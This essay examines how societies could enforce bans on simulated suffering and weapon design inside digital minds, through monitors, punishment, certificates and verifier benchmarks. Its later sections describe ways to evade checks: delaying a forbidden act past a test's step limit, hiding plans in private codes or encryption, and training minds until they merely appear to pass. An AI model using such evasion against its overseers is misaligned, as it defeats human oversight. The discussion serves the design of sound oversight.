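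A monitor might do better by intervening early. One elementary step is presumably not enough for anyone to suffer. If suffering takes a tenth of a second of simulated time, and simulating a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps, the monitor has about 10¹⁴ steps in which to act. It would need to recognise computations that are about to become suffering, and it would unnecessarily interrupt some that would have turned out to be harmless. Requiring it to interrupt only those that would have led to suffering, however long that took, would bring back the problem of prediction.

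The boot-sector monitor looks ahead by simulating a write, which leaves the disk untouched. But simulating enough of a person's future to see whether they will suffer may make them suffer. The monitor would then break the rule against suffering, and for Hamlen and colleagues, a mechanism that breaks a rule while enforcing it doesn't count as enforcing it.

What a monitor can enforce also depends on how it can intervene. If it can only stop programs, it can't enforce a rule that programs must never stop. Suppose a digital mind is running a detailed simulation of Fred, who is miserable. Stopping the simulation for good would end Fred's misery, but it would also kill him if he is a person. A society that also forbids killing simulated people would need a monitor that can do more than stop programs, such as pause Fred until somebody can move him to a better environment.

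### Punishment

Societies enforce most laws by waiting for a crime, proving it and punishing the offender, without inspecting anyone's brain in advance. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out using this method on programs, because anyone with the right records can confirm a violation that has already happened. A court would only have to judge one finished run, which is much easier than judging everything a program might do.

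Digital minds are programs, so a court could get unusually good evidence by rerunning a copy of the offender on the recorded inputs. If the offender is accused of violating the suffering ban, though, the rerun may repeat the crime against the same victim. The court would then need records from the original run that are detailed enough to show what happened without a rerun.

Punishment may deter minds, or their owners, from simulating victims deliberately. It does less to prevent suffering that arises as a side effect of prediction, since the offender may not know it happened. Punishment also can't undo the suffering. A person who existed for a minute inside a forecast is no longer there to be compensated. Somebody could perhaps run Fred again from a saved copy and treat him well, or restore him from a copy made before he suffered, so that he remembers none of it, but he would still have suffered.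 Punishment is also a poor remedy once a pathogen has spread, so legislators who feared weapons would still want to stop the design before it left the mind.

### The test inside the monitor

A monitor checks a program at each moment of its run instead of beforehand, but it still needs a procedure for deciding whether the computation is forbidden. Schneider's monitors use tests that always stop with a yes or no about the program's next step. Hamlen and colleagues likewise require a decidable test on the record of the run so far. A monitor for suffering therefore still requires a way to decide which states count as suffering, though this is easier because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

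To enforce the weapons ban, the legislators could use their list of forbidden recipes and their decoding program, though both have faults. Schneider warns that even a rule about sending messages is hard to write down, because a system may have many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep" inside it, and the test must cover them all. A mind has at least as many ways to think about a pathogen. The mind must also be unable to alter the monitor's memory.

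Nobody has a comparable list for the suffering ban. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a way to get one, called Access, Monitor, Prevent, without first settling which theory of consciousness is true. People would create an advanced digital system only if they could tell from its state what it experiences. They would then monitor its states and keep it out of any that indicate suffering.

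To find out what a system experiences, Saad and Bradley compare it with a human. They would admit a digital system to this comparison only if a possible series of systems, which nobody has to build, links it to a normally functioning person. Each system in the series must work in the same way, down to the level of detail that determines behaviour, and must differ from its neighbours in at most a tenth of its parts.

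Saad and Bradley argue that the two ends of the series have similar experiences, using David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing your neurons with chips. Suppose you are looking at a red apple during the operation, and the finished chip brain would see it as green. If the surgeons replace a tenth of your brain at a time, at least one of the ten replacements must noticeably change how the apple looks. Now suppose they install a switch between that tenth of your brain and its replacement. As they flip it back and forth, the apple's colour dances before your eyes. But the chips do exactly what your neurons did, so you go on saying that nothing has changed. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that if the chip brain is conscious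 at all, its experiences are much like yours.

A critic can reply that your silence proves nothing, because the surgeons chose chips that would leave everything you say and do unchanged. You would report a steady red apple whatever happened to your experience. People also miss large changes in a picture if a brief flicker hides the moment of change. A defender can answer that those people weren't attending to the part that changed, whereas you are staring at the apple. Saad and Bradley add that if a rational mind could have a twin that worked the same way but was very wrong about its own experience, evolution would have produced the rational one only by lucky coincidence. This makes the premise plausible, but no experiment on behaviour could test it.

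Saad and Bradley accept that their argument conflicts with some theories, including integrated information theory, which they reject. If that theory is true and the chip brain feels nothing, monitoring it wastes effort but hurts nobody. They also don't claim that every system that works like a brain has feelings like a brain's. Their argument doesn't apply to a copy of you made of antimatter, even if it works exactly as you do, because nobody could swap your parts for its parts one at a time. Matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact.

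The proposal suits whole brain emulations, which are programs made by scanning a brain and reproducing its workings, but it excludes nearly everything machine learning is likely to produce. Even removing an emulation's capacity for pain would disqualify it, since it would no longer match any normally functioning person. Its makers would have to shield it from painful experiences, or change how it processes them without breaking the match. Saad and Bradley consider ways to admit more systems. For example, a system that passes could be given 1% more memory, and the result could be the starting point for the next increase. Enough steps would permit a memory of any size, but each one makes the comparison with a human less certain.

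Somebody must also verify that a system matches a human. The verification has to be theoretical, because building the series to find out would create systems that the proposal forbids until they have passed. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they even behave alike. But engineers who copy a brain part by part could record which part of the program corresponds to which part of the brain, and that record might serve as a certificate.

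Saad and Bradley are concerned with the suffering of the digital mind itself, whereas the suffering ban is about minds inside it. Their argument also helps with the ban, at least for emulations. When you imagine a grieving friend, you probably don't create a second person who grieves. An emulation that works as your brain does would imagine the friend in the same way, so it probably wouldn't create one either. But this doesn't cover a program that the emulation writes to simulate its friend and runs on separate hardware. That program is another digital system and would have to pass the comparison itself.

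### Encrypted minds

A monitor that can read a machine's memory may still be unable to interpret it if the data is encrypted. Suppose you want someone to add 5 and 7 for you without learning either number. You add a secret number, say 1,000, to each and hand over 1,005 and 1,007. The other person returns 2,012, and you subtract 2,000 to get 12. Fully homomorphic encryption works similarly but is far more secure, and it allows both addition and multiplication, which are enough to carry out any computation of limited length. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. The data stays encrypted throughout the computation, and only someone with the key can read the result.

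Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, examines the idea that our universe is a program running on somebody's computer. He assumes that a computer can work out the future of anything we can measure, and that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program. He then uses Rice's theorem to show that many mathematical questions about universes that simulate other universes, or themselves, are undecidable. An inspector would face such questions too, because the program that searches for a solution to an equation could, on finding one, simulate a whole world instead of one suffering person.

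Encryption adds a different obstacle, because only someone with the key can understand what is happening in an encrypted simulation. Wolpert asks what would happen if the beings who run our universe encrypted it and then lost the key. They could no longer observe anything about us, but the computation would continue exactly as before, so if it produces our experiences at all, we would presumably notice nothing. Similarly, a digital person could suffer on a machine whose owner had no way to find out.

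Because of Rice's theorem, an inspector cannot always predict what a program will do, even when its code is readable. If the program runs under secure encryption, a monitor also cannot recognise what it is doing now, even with a perfect test for suffering and access to every state. The states look like random noise, and the monitor can learn little more than how large the computation is and how long it takes. In principle anyone could try every possible key, so the obstacle is time rather than computability. It also depends on the unproved assumption that there is no quick way to break the encryption.

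A functionalist has good reason to think that a person in an encrypted simulation is as real as one in an unencrypted simulation. Someone might doubt that the encrypted simulation contains a person at all, because matching its states to a mind's takes a secret key. Searle's wall runs WordStar only under a contrived matching, and Tomasik would give such matchings little weight. But the key is short compared with the simulation, and the same key works at every step, while a matching for the wall has to contain practically the whole computation.

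A legislature could forbid encrypted computation on any hardware powerful enough to run a mind, but this would also deprive digital minds of a strong protection against people who want to read or alter their thoughts. A less drastic rule would require the owner to build an approved monitor into the mind before encrypting it, then give a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted program has this form. Inside the encryption, the monitor would test the mind's real states, and the program would idle instead of taking a forbidden step. Nobody outside would learn whether it had ever done so. This scheme would be very slow with present methods, and someone would still have to write the test.

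### What each method must see

A monitor that enforces the suffering ban has to follow the whole computation. Schneider notes that this can take a lot of extra computation, because some part of a machine's state changes with every instruction and the monitor must act each time. A monitor that only keeps weapon designs from leaving a mind can wait until the mind tries to send something, much as an operating system checks a program's permissions only when the program tries to open a file.

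| Method | What it must see | When | Can it act before anyone suffers? | Does it work on an encrypted mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before the run | Code and memory | Once, before the run | Yes, by refusing the program | No |
| Separate monitor | Every state | Throughout the run | Only if its test recognises the approach of suffering | No |
| Monitor written into the program | Code, to insert the monitor, and then every state from inside | Throughout the run | Only if its test recognises the approach of suffering | Yes, with a proof that the program contains it |
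| Certificate | The certificate and a fingerprint of the program | Once, before the run | Yes, if it covers the whole run | Yes |
| Punishment | Records of the run | Afterwards | No | Only with the key |

The methods also affect a mind's privacy differently. Bostrom and Shulman's inspector looks into a mind, reports any crime and forgets the rest. A separate monitor for the suffering ban would read every thought the mind had, and whoever controlled the monitor could change it to detect disloyalty instead of cruelty. A certificate with a zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the mind obeys the rule, but somebody must first have proved this for every thought the mind could have. A monitor needs no such proof, so it could supervise minds that nobody fully understands.

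## How often checks fail on ordinary programs and on programs built to mislead them

A society has less need of monitors if checks made before a program runs seldom fail. Rice's theorem implies that every check fails on infinitely many programs, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Those programs may be a tiny share of all programs, and an inspector might never meet one. Researchers have worked out or measured failure rates for random programs, software that people write, and programs written to defeat a particular check, and these rates differ enormously.

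### Random programs

For one common kind of Turing machine, a very simple check settles the halting problem for almost every program. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves this for machines whose tape has a left end but goes on forever to the right. The machine starts on the leftmost cell. For each state and symbol, its program gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. If an instruction would move the machine left from that cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends.

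If we fill in such a program at random, it has a 50% chance of falling off on the first step. After that, each move is like a fresh coin toss as long as the machine keeps entering new states, because it is following instructions it hasn't used before. George Pólya proved in 1921 that someone who steps left or right at the toss of a coin will eventually reach the edge with probability 1. About 92% of such walks fall off within 100 steps. A machine with very many states is unlikely to repeat one that early, so as the number of states grows, the share of programs that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%.

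The check runs a program until it halts, falls off the end of the tape or repeats a state, which takes at most n steps for a program with n states. It answers "don't know" only if a state repeats first. The check is never wrong. It almost always gives an answer, but only because almost all of these programs are broken and fall off the tape. Hamkins and Miasnikov count falling off as not halting, so almost no program halts under their definition, though almost every program would if falling off counted as halting.

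The proof fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, because the tape head has no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that a check settles at least 13.5% of programs on such a tape, namely those with no instruction that leads to the halting state. They call it unsatisfactory that the result depends on such a detail, and note that a similar detail could easily make almost every C++ program trivial, if every text with a syntax error counted as a C++ program that computes nothing.

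*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if a procedure can decide it on all but a negligible share of cases. Whether the halting problem is almost decidable depends on the programming language. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) study languages they call optimal, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They show that in such a language, the number of halting programs of up to n bits can't be described in much fewer than n bits.

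If a check for halting always stops, the share of programs on which it fails can't shrink towards zero as programs get longer. Suppose such a check fails on at most one in 2^d of the programs of up to n bits. We could run it on all of them and count how often it answers "halts". Writing down the difference between this count and the true number of programs that halt would take only about n − d bits. The check and the difference together would then describe the true number in about n − d bits, which is impossible if d is large.

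That share may still be extremely small. If the hard programs all start with the same 1,000 bits, they make up at most one in 2^1000 of the long programs, so a random draw would almost never produce one.

### Random programs in practice

Pérez-Acle measured failure rates on short programs for a simple machine with a few registers, each holding a number. He first ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every program that ever did the forbidden act X did it within six steps, so a test that ran each program for eight steps made no mistakes.

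He then drew 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a total of 2.2 million. Of these, 1.6% ever did X. The eight-step test caught all the programs with 4 instructions that did X, but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 16-step test missed at most 2.9% at any length, and a 32-step test at most 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and no test of 128 steps or more missed any. Longer programs can take longer to do X, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every length, but random programs that do X rarely take long to do it.

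These figures make checking look easier than it is. Since 98.4% of the programs never did X, a check that cleared every program without reading it would have been right 98.4% of the time. Pérez-Acle also excluded from the error counts every program whose right answer he couldn't establish. He could establish it if the program stopped, did X, fell into a recognisable cycle or contained no instruction for X. He would therefore have excluded a program that did X only after a very long and irregular computation.

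Longer tests didn't help with the rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Every test of 64 steps or more wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Lengthening the test changed little except which part of an endless report it compared. The two runs of each refused program published the same repeating sequence at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

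### Software that people write

The best evidence on programs written by people, rather than generated at random, comes from the yearly Competition on Software Verification, in which tools try to determine whether programs follow certain rules. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 36,402 tasks for C programs. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. For many tasks, it also had to supply a witness, evidence for its answer that another tool can try to confirm.

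A false alarm is a claim that a compliant program breaks the rule, and a wrong proof is a claim that a program keeps a rule that it breaks. The winners in four categories did as follows:

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | Right but unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C programs | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| Never call a certain function | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 365 | 2 | 0 |
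| Always stop | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 28 | 0 | 0 |

The third row covers a version of the halting problem, and one tool solved 83% of the tasks. The last row covers the programs closest to everyday software, such as Linux device drivers and command-line utilities. The best tool solved fewer than half of those tasks but made no mistakes.

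CPAchecker solved 21,632 tasks (59%), more than the winner, UAutomizer, and gave four false alarms and no wrong proofs. It came second because the overall score gives six categories equal weight, however many tasks each contains, and its biggest lead over UAutomizer was in the largest category. It produced no acceptable answer on 38% of the tasks, including those where it reached the time or memory limit or ended without a verdict. The scoring encourages developers to let a tool abstain when in doubt, because a correct proof gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 32.

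The same tool can do well on one kind of program and badly on another. In the detailed results from SV-COMP (2026), CPAchecker scored 927 out of 929 points on a collection of variants of a few small systems. On programs built around arrays, which are rows of stored values, it scored 59 out of 741, while the best tool scored 478.

Some checkers have high error rates. Infer, which points programmers to likely bugs, scored −104,028 on a set of 6,789 programs that all comply. A tool loses 16 points for each false alarm, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502 of them. Its developers no longer take part in the competition. False alarms matter less in a tool that advises programmers than in one used to decide which minds may run.

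The better tools would probably make mistakes more often on new programs than they do in the competition. The tasks are public, and during a training phase the organisers run the tools on them and the developers fix whatever went wrong. Each task also needs a known right answer, so the collection leaves out programs that nobody has been able to classify, much as Pérez-Acle's error counts do.

### Flight-control code

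The best-known success with a large program in use is Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues began to build in Paris in 2001. It uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values. In 2003 it analysed the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. It proved that the software would never divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside an array, and it raised no false alarms. The developers later applied it to the Airbus A380.

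This code was unusually easy to analyse. Engineers drew diagrams of the control system, and a program translated them into C, so the same few patterns recur thousands of times. The code has no functions that call themselves and allocates no additional memory while it runs. One main loop repeats at fixed intervals for at most the length of a flight. The rules were also easy to state, since whether a division is safe depends only on the values its divisor can take at that line.

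Even so, an early version of Astrée raised about 1,200 false alarms on a 75,000-line program of the same family. Its developers reduced this to 11 by studying the causes and adding new kinds of description, including one for the digital filters that smooth sensor readings. They could fit the analyser to the programs because they could examine them and because the next program in the family would be similar. An inspector could hope for similar results only with minds about as uniform as flight-control code.

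### Programs written against the check

A check can fail every time if whoever wrote the program knows how the check works. For each of eight checkers, Pérez-Acle wrote a program that asks for the checker's verdict and does the opposite. Only the checker that ran programs for the full time limit was ever right about these programs, and it was also right about 40 ordinary test programs. One of the other checkers judged programs by their length, and another searched the text for the instruction that does the forbidden computation.

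Even a checker that flipped a coin was wrong at all eight time limits Pérez-Acle tried. The simulations are deterministic, so the program could run the checker itself and get the same flip. If the program couldn't have predicted the flip, it would have succeeded only about half the time. But Pérez-Acle proves that coins don't help in general. If a checker that flips coins were right about every program with a probability of at least 2/3, one could compute its most likely answer and get a checker that is always right without coins, which is impossible.

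An attacker can often evade a check with a simple method. If a test runs programs for 1,000 steps, a program can count to 1,000 and then do the forbidden computation. Cryptography can also hide what a program computes, even from someone who has all of its code.

A sound check that refuses every doubtful program never clears a program built to mislead it, however clever the author is. In practice, an attacker would look for flaws that make the check less sound than its designers believe, as people have done with the Linux verifier. UAutomizer gave only three wrong proofs in more than 36,000 tasks. An ordinary programmer might never run into the flaws behind them, but an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly until somebody fixed it.

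A failure rate measured on a sample is of little use for such programs, because the attacker decides which programs the inspector sees. A more useful measure is how much work it takes to get one forbidden program past the check. If minds can be copied, a single success may be enough for any number of forbidden minds, since every identical copy will also pass.

### Where a digital mind belongs

A trained mind is very different from a random program. Nearly all random programs halt or loop almost at once, and training discards any system that does so. The systems that remain perform long computations in which early results affect much later ones. Such programs are rare in a random sample, and a check's record on the rest of the sample is no evidence of how well it works on them.

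Like flight-control code, trained networks repeat a few simple operations many times in loops of fixed length. An analyser might well prove that a network never divides by zero. But the network could still be computing the recipe for a pathogen, and detecting this would require knowing what its numbers represent. Engineers chose what each number in flight-control code represents and could explain it to the people who built the analyser, but nobody chose this for a trained network or for a mind made by scanning a brain.

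A mind that nobody can read isn't necessarily hostile. Most minds may have no wish to design weapons or simulate victims, and no interest in how the inspector works. However, a mind can come to resemble a program written to mislead the check without anyone intending it. If developers keep adjusting a mind until it passes the check, they may remove the forbidden computation or only change it into a form the check doesn't recognise, and they can't tell which from the verdict. A check is therefore more informative if nobody has used it to train the minds it examines.

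If an inspector of minds did only as well as the best tool did on software systems, it would reach no verdict on more than half of all minds. I know of no evidence that minds would be easier to check than device drivers, and the rules for minds are much harder to state.

### Minds that cooperate and minds that resist

A mind, unlike a device driver, can help others inspect it. It could keep its plans in a form that others can read, point out which parts of its memory matter, or supply a certificate that the inspector can check. The inspector doesn't need to trust the mind to use a certificate, because a bad certificate fails the check no matter who wrote it.

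In the competition, other tools tried to confirm 105,754 witnesses for claims that a program keeps its rule. Beyer and Strejček report that the best of these tools settled 74,061 of them, or 70%, and wrongly confirmed 11. The organisers decided most of the right answers by a vote among the tools, so the number of mistakes is uncertain. CPAchecker took about 40 seconds of processor time for each task it solved and about 19 seconds for each witness it settled. The two sets of programs differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that witnesses save much less time than one might expect, given that they are meant to make checking easy.

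Tools can't yet supply such evidence for some programs. The competition supported no witness format for showing that a program with arrays or floating-point numbers never calls a certain function. A neural network consists mostly of arrays of floating-point numbers, so even a fully cooperative mind might have no accepted way to provide this evidence.

An honest mind might also be unable to show that it runs no forbidden computations. People can't report what their neurons are doing, and such a mind may know as little about its own workings. If it says that it has never simulated anyone who suffers, it may be wrong even though it is sincere.

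A mind that resists inspection could keep its plans in a private code, or arrange to do X only after the inspection. It has to prepare this in advance, since a paused mind can't react to the inspector's questions. Resistance doesn't prove guilt, because a mind may want privacy for the same reasons people do. An inspector who refuses every mind that withholds evidence would catch some that have something to hide, but would also punish those that value privacy or have no evidence to give.

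### What one would have to measure

To find out where digital minds fall between ordinary programs and programs built to mislead checks, researchers would need a sample of the minds an inspector will meet, a fixed check with a deadline, and a forbidden act they can recognise with certainty. They could use a harmless stand-in for the forbidden act, such as silently solving a particular chess problem. They would build some minds that solve the problem and others that don't, then count how many of the first group the check clears and how many of the second it refuses.

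Researchers would have to test a check separately on minds that help the inspector, minds that ignore the inspector, and minds whose makers know the check and try to defeat it. For the first two groups, they would measure how often the check clears a violator. If it cleared none of 3,000 independently made violators, they could be about 95% confident that it clears fewer than one in 1,000 violators of that kind. For the last group, they would record how much time and computing the makers needed to get a violator past the check.

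We could learn a good deal about the weapons ban from such an experiment, provided that designing a pathogen is about as easy to detect as solving a chess problem. We would learn less about the suffering ban, because nobody can yet label a sample of minds by whether they contain someone who suffers, and making violators to test the check would create the victims the ban is meant to protect.
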